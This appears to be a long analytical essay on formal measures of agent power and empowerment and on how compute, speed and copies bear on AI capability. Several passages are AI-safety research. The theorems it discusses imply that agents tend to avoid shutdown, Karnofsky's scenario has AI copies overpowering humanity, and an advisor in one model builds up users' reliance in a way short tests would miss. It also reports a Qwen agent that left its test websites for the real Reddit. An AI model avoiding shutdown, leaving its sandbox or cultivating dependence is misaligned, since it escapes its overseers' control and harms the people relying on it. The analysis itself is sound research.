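Turner and colleagues devised POWER to examine the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. They argue by counting goals, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. Death gets the 10 in two of these, so an optimal player stays alive in the other four. Staying alive also has more POWER, because it leaves two possible end states rather than one.

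Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then under certain conditions at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. They conclude that agents that maximise their average reward will tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown is usually a single state with no way out.

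Seeking POWER isn't necessarily optimal, however. In one example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of only 2/3, but the second action is optimal twice as often. For most goals, going to the state with more POWER would be a detour.

Turner and colleagues analyze optimal policies, but they concede that learned policies are rarely optimal. An optimal policy for something as complicated as a company would have to correctly handle every possible email and every possible reply. They also concede that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, which their model does not allow for.

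Turner and Tadepalli reply that the argument requires only *retargetable* decision-making, not optimal agents. In the Pac-Man example, a way of making decisions is retargetable from death to fruit if some fixed rearrangement of its settings, such as swapping the rewards for death and the cherry, turns every setting that favours death into one that favours fruit. At least as many settings must then favour fruit as favour death. If *n* different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many settings must favour fruit. An agent that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable.

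Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects objects. DQN, a learning algorithm, is too poor at exploring to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards can retarget it to the other rooms. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and find a sword. If keys are worth more than swords, it takes the key in the first room and stays there. Swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. They expect more capable learning algorithms to be more retargetable in general.

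Capability therefore matters to this argument even though it doesn't affect POWER. Both algorithms have the same options in the first room, but the argument from counting goals applies only to an agent skilled enough to reach the additional outcomes. Even their "random" agent needs skill, because it picks a final outcome at random and then does whatever brings that outcome about. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

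Retargetability makes the result about behaviour much more realistic, but Turner and Tadepalli still measure a state's power by how well an optimal agent would do there on average. They also note that rewards shape an agent during training but don't guarantee that the trained agent will pursue reward, so it is uncertain whether rearranging the rewards would rearrange the agent's goals.

### Critics of the power-seeking theorems

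Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mainly disputes what the theorems imply about AI systems. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could avoid the danger by telling agents about it. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

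The choice of how to divide outcomes into states is a serious problem for the measures as well as the theorems. Dividing one end state into ten raises POWER from 1/2 to 10/11, and raises empowerment from zero to 3.3 bits if the agent's sensors can distinguish them. The numbers therefore mean little unless the modeler has a good reason for treating two outcomes as different.

Thorstad also objects to treating a count of goals as a probability. In his example, he can help an old lady across the road or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a set of values that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements of his values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, developers don't pick an AI system's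 goals at random from all possible rearrangements.

He is right about this, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. How reassuring this is depends on how often training produces the goals developers intend, which the theorems don't address. The objection does not count against POWER as a description of a setting, since a robber and a helpful stranger at the same crossing have the same options.

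Thorstad adds, much as Bales does, that seeking power in this sense needn't mean disempowering anybody, since an agent that wanted to save whales would seek it too. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Tarsney, also a philosopher, is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He objects that the existing theorems assume particular kinds of environment and agents that add up rewards over time. He instead uses decision trees in which an agent can have any preferences over the final outcomes. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no measure of power that is useful in this way can rank all of an agent's options.

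Suppose one option guarantees a choice between two outcomes, and another gives an even chance of a choice among ten outcomes or of a single outcome with no choice. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an ideal agent can expect 0.667 from the guaranteed choice and 0.705 from the gamble, so the gamble has more POWER. If instead each outcome has a 90% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gives 0, the guaranteed choice has more POWER, because the agent can expect 0.99 from it and only 0.95 from the gamble. Which option has more POWER depends on how easily outcomes satisfy the agent, so somebody who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't predict which option it will take.

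This matters less when one option is close to absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would do at least as well as with any other option, whether its goals were modest or extreme. Tarsney therefore thinks that the usefulness of power better predicts what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining almost complete control.

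## Formal measures that include the agent's own skill

POWER and empowerment describe what a setting would let an ideal agent do. To estimate what a real agent would do there, we can replace the ideal policy with the agent's actual one. In the earlier example with three end states, an ideal agent averages 0.75 and one that picks at random averages 0.5. An agent that finds the best option 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random averages 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65.

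The setting determines how much an agent can gain by choosing well, here 0.25, and skill determines what share of that gain it gets, here 60%. Giving the same agent ten end states would raise its average to 0.745. Training it to find the best of three 90% of the time would raise the average to 0.725, so in this case wider access helps slightly more than a large improvement in skill.

A real agent's share would probably fall as its options multiplied, because it would have more to compare. *General agents contain world models* (2025) allows for something similar by describing an agent with two numbers. One is the furthest its chance of achieving a goal can fall below an ideal agent's, and the other is the maximum complexity of the goals for which that limit holds.

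### Effective empowerment

Measuring an agent's share directly would require somebody to write a large set of goals and score the agent on each. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead use *effective empowerment*, the information that an agent's actions, chosen as it really chooses them, carry about what happens later:

*ℰ*(*π*) = E<sub>*s*</sub>[*I*(*a*; *s*<sub>∗</sub> | *s*)]

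Here *π* is the agent's policy, *s* is a state it visits and *a* is the action it takes there. *s*<sub>∗</sub> is the state at a randomly chosen later moment, with nearer moments more likely. *I* is the number of bits the action reveals about the later state to somebody who already knows *s*, and E<sub>*s*</sub> averages this over the states the agent visits. Classical empowerment, or *potential* empowerment, is the highest value that any way of choosing actions could achieve. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes potential empowerment as a measure of how good a state is, and effective empowerment as a measure of how good a set of policies is from that state.

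An agent's potential empowerment can be much greater than the information its actions actually carry. In an example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Its potential empowerment is 1 bit, because it could take the one action with a different effect half the time. If it takes all 100 actions equally often, they carry only about 0.08 bits.

Song and colleagues expect effective empowerment to track an agent's average success over many goals. They adapt a proof that, under certain assumptions, average reward has a lower bound that rises with effective empowerment. This guarantee is weak because the bound shrinks as an agent becomes more consistent at choosing well, and because the reward includes a bonus for varying one's actions. An agent with low effective empowerment might also still do very well. Most of the support for their hypothesis therefore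 has to come from experiments.

### Tests on language models

In a small world, one can calculate effective empowerment by counting how often each action in each state leads to each later state. Counting works badly for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would be counted as two states when they describe the same one. Song and colleagues built an estimator, EELMA, that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They train it to pick out what really happened later in a run from a batch of states taken from other runs, once with only the current observation and once with the action as well. The more the action helps, the more information it carries about the future.

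The first tests used worlds simple enough to check by counting. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, moved around a five-by-five grid in three layouts. In the first, immovable boxes confined it to two squares. In the second, it had an open route between immovable boxes. In the third, boxes surrounded it but it could move them. Effective empowerment was lowest in the first layout and highest in the third. The model was the same in all three, so the differences came from what each layout allowed.

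Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Four disks have 81 possible arrangements. Effective empowerment was higher when the disks were spread out than when they were all on one rod and only the smallest could move.

EELMA ranked states in nearly the same order as the direct counts did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 across the grids and the puzzle. It was also much more accurate than counting when another model reworded the descriptions of the grid, with a typical error of 0.048 bits rather than 0.302. It was less reliable on reworded Tower of Hanoi states, where in one comparison its average estimate was 0.025 bits and the true average was 0.295.

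Song and colleagues then made the puzzles harder, with up to seven boxes on a four-by-four grid and up to five disks. Effective empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum, and the agents' rewards fell too. This is the closest the experiments come to measuring the 60% in the opening example, because the maximum depends on the puzzle and the shortfall depends on the agent. Song and colleagues suggest that people who understood the rules would lose less as the puzzles grew, but they didn't test any.

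Changing the agent also changed its score. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting an agent see its last three responses, instead of none, raised its Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Neither change affects the model's weights, but Sharkey and colleagues define the AI system to include standing instructions, so under their definition an instruction to reason can increase the system's capability. Larger Qwen2.5 models generally scored higher than smaller ones, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 showed no such pattern.

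### Web browsing and customer service

More realistic tests used WebArena, a collection of working copies of websites. On three of its four sites, effective empowerment correlated with performance at 0.83 to 0.94, though Song and colleagues compared only four models. They found no clear relationship on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than for simpler measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were.

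The performance score in these tests gives less credit for slower successes. On three of the four sites, OpenAI's o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o but had lower effective empowerment. On the Reddit copy, for instance, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but effective empowerment was 0.39 bits for o3 and 0.71 bits for GPT-4o. o3 generally needed more steps, so an auditor who cared only about whether an agent would eventually succeed could rank these two models wrongly using this measure.

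A Qwen model did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high effective empowerment. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test copy of Reddit and went to outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat its score as artificially high, which is right if the aim is to predict task success. But someone worried about practical power would want the measure to give a high score here, because the agent had reached websites outside its test environment.

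Results from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents that use software tools, are harder to defend. On airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 model scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 on the measure, in the same order as their performance. On retail tasks, where all three failed at least 93% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented tool commands, and the measure counted the varied error messages as effects of their actions.

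The experiment most relevant to access concerned a login. The researchers changed one WebArena site so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory it failed in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. Full use of the site was therefore a reachable capability for one agent and, in these tests, not for the other two. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True information can't be negative, but EELMA's estimates can.)

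Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect when an agent gains access, without listing every dangerous action in advance. This seems promising, but their standard instructions for web agents include the address of a page of passwords, so the agents probably weren't bypassing any attempt to keep them out.

### Why a skilled agent can score zero

A chess program that beats everyone but always plays the same move in the same position has zero effective empowerment. Anyone who knows the program and the position can predict the move, so seeing it reveals nothing more about the rest of the game. A program that sometimes chose a worse move at random would score higher. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that if an agent maps each state directly to an action, the information between action and next state, given the current state, is close to zero.

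The language models in the experiments scored above zero partly because Song and colleagues varied the goals. An agent in the middle of the grid might go left in one run and right in another because its goal is in a different corner. The state given to EELMA includes the agent's position but not its goal, so the move is informative. Even a deterministic agent would score above zero over many such runs, but it would score zero if the goal were part of the state.

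The measure therefore rises when an agent's choices vary for reasons that the state doesn't show, and when each choice continues to affect where the agent ends up. Skill raises the score mainly by making the effects of choices last. Suppose one agent is sent to room A or room B with equal probability, goes there and stays. Its first move carries 1 bit about where it will be at any later time. Another agent picks a room at random at every step, so its first move carries 1 bit about the next step and nothing about any step after that.

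An agent that reliably does one job can score low on effective empowerment whatever else it is able to do, because its behavior varies little. An agent with administrator credentials that always makes the same nightly backup would score near zero, although it could delete every file on the network. Effective empowerment thus depends partly on propensity, which practical power leaves out. An auditor can reasonably treat a sudden rise in the score as a warning, but a low score doesn't show that an agent is harmless.

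*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) partly avoids the problem by measuring the information that a choice of skill, rather than a single action, carries about the future. If the skills are thought of as commands, each given equally often, a deterministic agent that goes to a different place for each of four commands scores 2 bits, and one that goes to the same place for two of them scores 1.5. This works well for an agent that does what people tell it, but an agent that understood all four commands and ignored them would score zero.

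An auditor would like to know something closer to what *Active Inference* (2026) calls "true empowerment". This is what the agent can actually do, as opposed to what its surroundings would allow or what it thinks it could do. The paper does not use true empowerment as a measure because it has no operational definition.

### Influencing and being influenced

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, pair empowerment with *plasticity*, the amount of information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. They treat an agent and its environment as two systems exchanging signals, so the environment's influence on the agent is the same quantity as the agent's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

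An agent can't have maximum learning and maximum control over the same period. Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on, so the mouse can only learn. At the other end, the lever gives the mouse full control of the light, but the mouse learns nothing about the coin. An agent can still learn for a while and then act on what it has learned.

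In this framework, too, a deterministic agent has zero empowerment. Engineers would say that a thermostat controls a room very well if it keeps the room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. But the temperature determines when it switches the heating on or off, so its actions add no information of their own. Empowerment measures how many different things an agent's choices bring about, not how reliably it brings about one thing.

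Abel and colleagues also define empowerment for a chosen set of agents, as the most that any agent in the set could achieve. The result describes only the setting if the set contains every possible agent, and what a particular agent really does if the set contains only that agent. One could also limit the set to agents with a certain amount of memory or computing power. Narrowing the set can never increase the result. The formula therefore accounts for capability through the choice of set, but somebody still has to decide which agents are like the real one.

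### Measuring human power

Heitzig and Potham measure the power of people who share an environment with an AI system, because they want to build systems that protect it. They introduced their approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate *C*<sub>*g*</sub>, her chance of achieving it given how she and everyone else would really behave, reduced if it would take a long time. With the setting they suggest, her power in bits is

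*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>2</sup>

A person who can bring about whichever of three outcomes she wants has log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits of power, the same as her classical empowerment. If she finds the right option 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random, she succeeds 73% of the time and has 0.69 bits of power. The measure squares the chances of success, which makes reliability count for more. Two outcomes she can always achieve give her 1 bit, while four that she can each achieve half the time give her zero.

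Unlike classical empowerment, this measure can fall when a person gets more options. Heitzig and Potham assume that people usually choose well but make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. On their model, someone who picks the right one of six options about 60% of the time would pick the right one of 100 only about 7% of the time. Her power would fall from about 1.1 bits to −1.1, while her classical empowerment would rise from 2.6 to 6.6. Adding affordances can therefore reduce what a person achieves if it makes her choose much less well.

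A person's power also depends on other agents. In the 2025 version, a person plans as if the AI system will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so a binding commitment from the system can increase her power. The researchers trained a simulated robot to increase the power of a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way, without knowing where she wanted to go. These results depend on an accurate model of how people behave, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but wrong model could lead to "wishful thinking".

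An assistant that helps one person can reduce another's power. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in randomly generated grids. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with a trained assistant and with one that acted at random. In one condition, the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost empowerment in 96% of layouts when the assistant was trained to work out and serve the user's goal, and in 27% when it was trained to increase the user's empowerment. The layouts and the assistant's powers were the same, so the bystander's remaining power depended on what the assistant tended to do.

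*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers the worst case instead. In its setup, an AI system can only give advice, and a person follows that advice some fraction of the time and otherwise acts on her own plan. Her power is the value she can guarantee however bad the advice is. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and she follows advice 20% of the time, she can guarantee an average of 0.8. The system's power is how far it could move events from the course they would have taken without it.

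In Oberman's model, the person's reliance can grow as she uses the system. The system may then gain power without having tools or becoming more skilled, because the person herself is its affordance. In his example, an adviser that earns approval in each round has a reason to build up reliance if sessions last 16 rounds, but not if they last 15. A test with short sessions could therefore miss the behaviour.

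The table shows where each measure puts the parts of practical power.

| Measure | Capability | Affordances | Opportunity | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Ideal | Available actions and their effects | Starting state | Part of the environment |
| Classical empowerment | Ideal | Available actions and the effects the agent can sense | Starting state | Part of the environment |
| Effective empowerment (Song and colleagues) | Actual policy, which also reflects propensity | Actions the agent uses and their effects | States the agent visits | Part of the environment |
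| Effective empowerment of a bystander (Yang and colleagues) | Bystander's actual policy | Actions the bystander uses, as far as the assistant leaves them effective | States that arise with the assistant present | Actual policies of the assistant and user |
| Empowerment of a set of agents (Abel and colleagues) | Which agents the set includes | Signals the agent can send and how the environment responds | Chosen period | Can be the environment itself |
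| Human power (Heitzig and Potham) | Model of how the person chooses | Available actions and the goals they can achieve | Current state | Models of how they behave |
| Guaranteed value (Oberman) | Best plan that doesn't use the advice | Actions the person still controls | Current state and level of reliance | Worst possible advice |

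## Whether speed, copies and runtime compute are resources or capabilities

Someone who uses Abel and colleagues' measure can limit it to agents with a certain amount of computing power, which makes computing power part of the agent. The EU's code of practice instead lists computing power with the affordances. It is hard to say which is right, because a model running on a thousand times more hardware can do much more with the same weights.

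AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, shows how much runtime compute can improve performance. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a search that uses the network to look ahead. Without the search, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. With the search, the same network reached 5,185, far above the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. With a gap of 2,130 points, the searching version should lose only about one game in 200,000 to the network alone.

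This extra strength comes from *runtime compute*, the computing power used to run a trained model. It looks like a resource because a data centre can rent it out by the hour, meter it and cut it off, all without changing the network's file. But anybody testing whether AlphaGo Zero could beat a champion would let it search, and would count the resulting strength as the program's own, even though most of that strength depends on the search. Nor could they test the program without any runtime compute, because it couldn't choose a move.

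### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group as Grace's summary, briefly describes the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work they can divide and do in parallel. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than humans at everything else.

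Better hardware can make a model faster, and more hardware can run more copies of it. Quality comes mostly from training. But Bostrom points out that a collective can improve through better organisation as well as more members. A thousand badly organised copies might all do the same work.

Longer thinking doesn't fit neatly under any of the three. Suppose a mathematician gives a model one hour to prove a theorem, and it fails. On hardware ten times as fast, it could do the same thinking and fail in six minutes. It could also use the whole hour to do what would have been ten hours of thinking on the old hardware, and find the proof. Solving a problem it had failed to solve before looks like an improvement in quality, although only the speed has changed.

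Speed can substitute for quality only when the required speedup is achievable. With pencil, paper and unlimited time, a person could carry out every step of a program that plays Go better than she does. This could be taken to show that every difference in quality is really a difference in speed. But if the program needed a thousand trillion steps to choose a move, and she did one every ten seconds, the move would take her about 300 million years.

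### How many copies the hardware could run

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the hardware that trained it can afterwards run a great many copies. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky used this to argue that AI systems might overpower humanity without being cleverer than people. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical system, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person can do from a computer. Karnofsky assumed that training it would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations and running it 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces.

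Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and offered them as a simplified example. The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one uses. If every copy used a thousand times as much in order to reason at length, the 300 million would become 300,000. A company with a fixed amount of hardware therefore has to choose between running more copies and letting each one reason for longer.

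Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more recent estimate on the same basis in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of instances of it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. That is far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million, but Amodei also expects each instance to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so a few million of them might do as much work as tens or hundreds of millions of people.

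*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, starts from the world's chips rather than one company's training hardware. It estimates how many AI chips manufacturers can make from the memory shipped between 2025 and 2027, and how many agents each chip can run. If those chips ran today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Assuming a 40-hour week, that implies roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running around the clock. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

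These are hours of work, and the quality varies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test in which six models, among them Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A hundred million agents below that standard might be very useful for some jobs and nearly worthless for others, depending on whether more agents can make up for lower quality.

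### What a thousand copies can do

Copies help less when parts of a task have to wait for other parts. If a fraction *s* of the work must happen in sequence and *n* copies share the rest equally, they finish faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If a tenth of the task is sequential, a thousand copies finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.0009) = 9.9 times faster than one copy would. A single copy running ten times as fast would finish slightly sooner.

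| Share of the work done in sequence | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | Any number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | at most 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | at most 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | at most 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | at most 1,000 |

These figures overstate the speedup because they assume that the copies spend no time communicating. They also assume that the task stays the same size, which is often wrong, as the computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988. Suppose an agent needs an hour to plan a search and nine hours to search a database. A thousand copies splitting the search would finish in about an hour and half a minute. But their owner might prefer to wait ten hours and have them search a thousand times as much data. One copy would need 9,001 hours for that, so the thousand copies would be about 900 times as fast.

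Waiting for the outside world limits what extra speed can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed matters little for most work, and such waiting is one reason they could be right. Adding copies can't bring the ten-hour job below the hour of planning. A faster agent could shorten that hour too, but if half of it is spent waiting for a laboratory instrument, the job will still take at least half an hour.

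A team can also have every copy attempt the whole task. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of a hundred will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of a thousand almost always will. This is useful only if the team can identify the successful attempt, for example by using a proof checker on formal proofs. Without such a check, the team might choose the most common answer. But if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, adding copies makes the team almost certain to choose the wrong one. Copies of one model are especially likely to share a mistake. More attempts also don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

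For some work, it hardly matters whether a company spends its money on copies of an AI system or on people. A company with 100,000 invoices to check could rent a thousand copies for a morning or hire a few hundred clerks for some weeks. But it couldn't recruit and train the clerks in a morning, whereas every copy starts with the same skills and instructions.

Adding people helps less when the parts of a job depend on one another. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Someone has to teach the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the number of people, from 45 pairs among ten people to 499,500 among a thousand. Copies of an AI system need less teaching, but each still has to find out what the others have done since they started.

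Greater numbers can't always make up for lower ability. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an internet chess game against Garry Kasparov, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won, though he said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, but paying ten thousand more club players to join would not have made it as strong as Kasparov.

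Copies can't replace people in every task either. A thousand agents can't sign a document that the law requires a human director to sign, or carry a sample to a freezer. Money can't always buy more copies, since chips may be scarce. Li and Bye base their estimate on memory shipments because a shortage of memory limits how many chips anyone can make.

### Scores and their falling cost

According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, more compute for training and running models is fundamentally what allows AI capabilities to advance. OpenAI reported an early example in September 2024, when it tested its model o1 on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. The model's weights were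 the same throughout, but going from 74% to 93% took about a thousand times as much computing.

The gains can be larger when tests show which attempt worked. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a DeepSeek model a set of real software faults to repair. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, counting a fault as fixed if any attempt worked. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt each. On this task, a weaker model with more runtime compute could therefore fix more faults than a stronger one with less, as long as someone ran the tests.

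Developers can also trade training compute for runtime compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs of many sizes to play Hex. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play as well as before using about a fifteenth of the runtime compute. The ratio will be different for other tasks. Still, this trade-off makes it hard to call strength from training a capability and strength from runtime compute only a resource, since an opponent couldn't tell which one she was facing.

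*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold two years later.

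Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. Benchmark prices also leave out some of the costs of real work, such as retries and paying someone to check the result. Some of the fall in prices may come from companies selling at a loss, as a reader objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's post.

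Even so, the fall in prices matters to anyone who treats runtime compute as a resource and limits it. Suppose a bank lets an agent spend $100 a day on computing. At Epoch AI's rate, the same $100 would buy what had cost $1,300 a year earlier, or about $17,000 two years earlier. A limit on hardware would loosen too, though more slowly. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who counted only arithmetic operations would have missed much of that growth. The bank would have to switch to newer models to get most of the fall in benchmark prices.

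### The search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a large team of agents had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. They collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a kind of enzyme that makes DNA by copying RNA, then chose 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. One of the 20, found in viruses that infect bacteria, had a long array of evenly spaced repeats beside the enzyme's gene. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

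The agents did a total of 19,950 hours of work. A single copy would have needed about two years and three months without a break, and a person working 2,000 hours a year at the same pace would have needed about ten years. If the agents shared the enzymes equally, each had about 210 to examine. Much of this work could run in parallel, because one agent can examine an enzyme without knowing what another has found. Choosing the best 20 is harder to divide because it requires comparisons.

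The amount of laboratory work did not fall. Human scientists tested the system and found that the array is copied into short RNA molecules when a virus infects a bacterium. Nobody yet knows what it does or has shown that it edits genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation on a private account. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, which Anthropic denies. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. According to Recul, he thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University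 of Texas at Austin called such systems "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

If Mestre is right about his own work, a small team could find the pattern without 950 agents, and the extra copies mainly saved time. That would make them a collective in Bostrom's sense, with no sign of higher quality. Since Mestre also used Claude, his case doesn't show what people could have found unaided. A better test would give one copy the same instructions and two years, or give the 950 copies instructions from someone who knew little biology. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do.

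### What somebody else could take away

One possible test is that something is a resource if somebody else can remove it without otherwise changing the system. An agent's web browser is a resource by this test, but its ability to read French isn't. Speed and runtime compute seem to be resources too. A cloud company can move a model to slower chips or halve its thinking time, then restore both the next day without retraining it. Someone also has to keep supplying the speed and compute. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over all their users, but that every use of a model adds a further cost.

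Copies are harder to classify. If Anthropic had switched off 949 of its 950 agents, the last one would have had the same weights and skills. The copies are therefore resources if "the system" means the model. If it means the team, switching off 949 agents doesn't leave the system otherwise the same, just as losing all but one of its staff would change a hospital.

Compute already used for training fails the test altogether, because removing the training machines doesn't change the model's weights. Training compute is a removable resource until the developer uses it, and then it becomes capability. This is why switching off a model's hardware can't bring the model back under the EU's threshold for training compute.

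Runtime compute can become capability in the same way. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves that its search chose, so the next version of the network could pick, without searching, some of the moves that the previous version had needed a search to find. The network would have kept this improvement even if the search had later been removed. Developers can similarly have a language model reason at length about many problems and then train it, or a smaller model, on the best answers. A limit on runtime compute would prevent this gain only if it were imposed before that training.

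The test can also misclassify a capability as a resource. Developers can sometimes train a model to lose a particular skill, such as knowledge of dangerous chemistry, with little effect on its other skills. The skill would then count as a resource because somebody else had removed it. Allowing only removals that leave the weights unchanged would fix this case, but it would make everything outside the weights a resource, including the search that most people would consider part of AlphaGo Zero.

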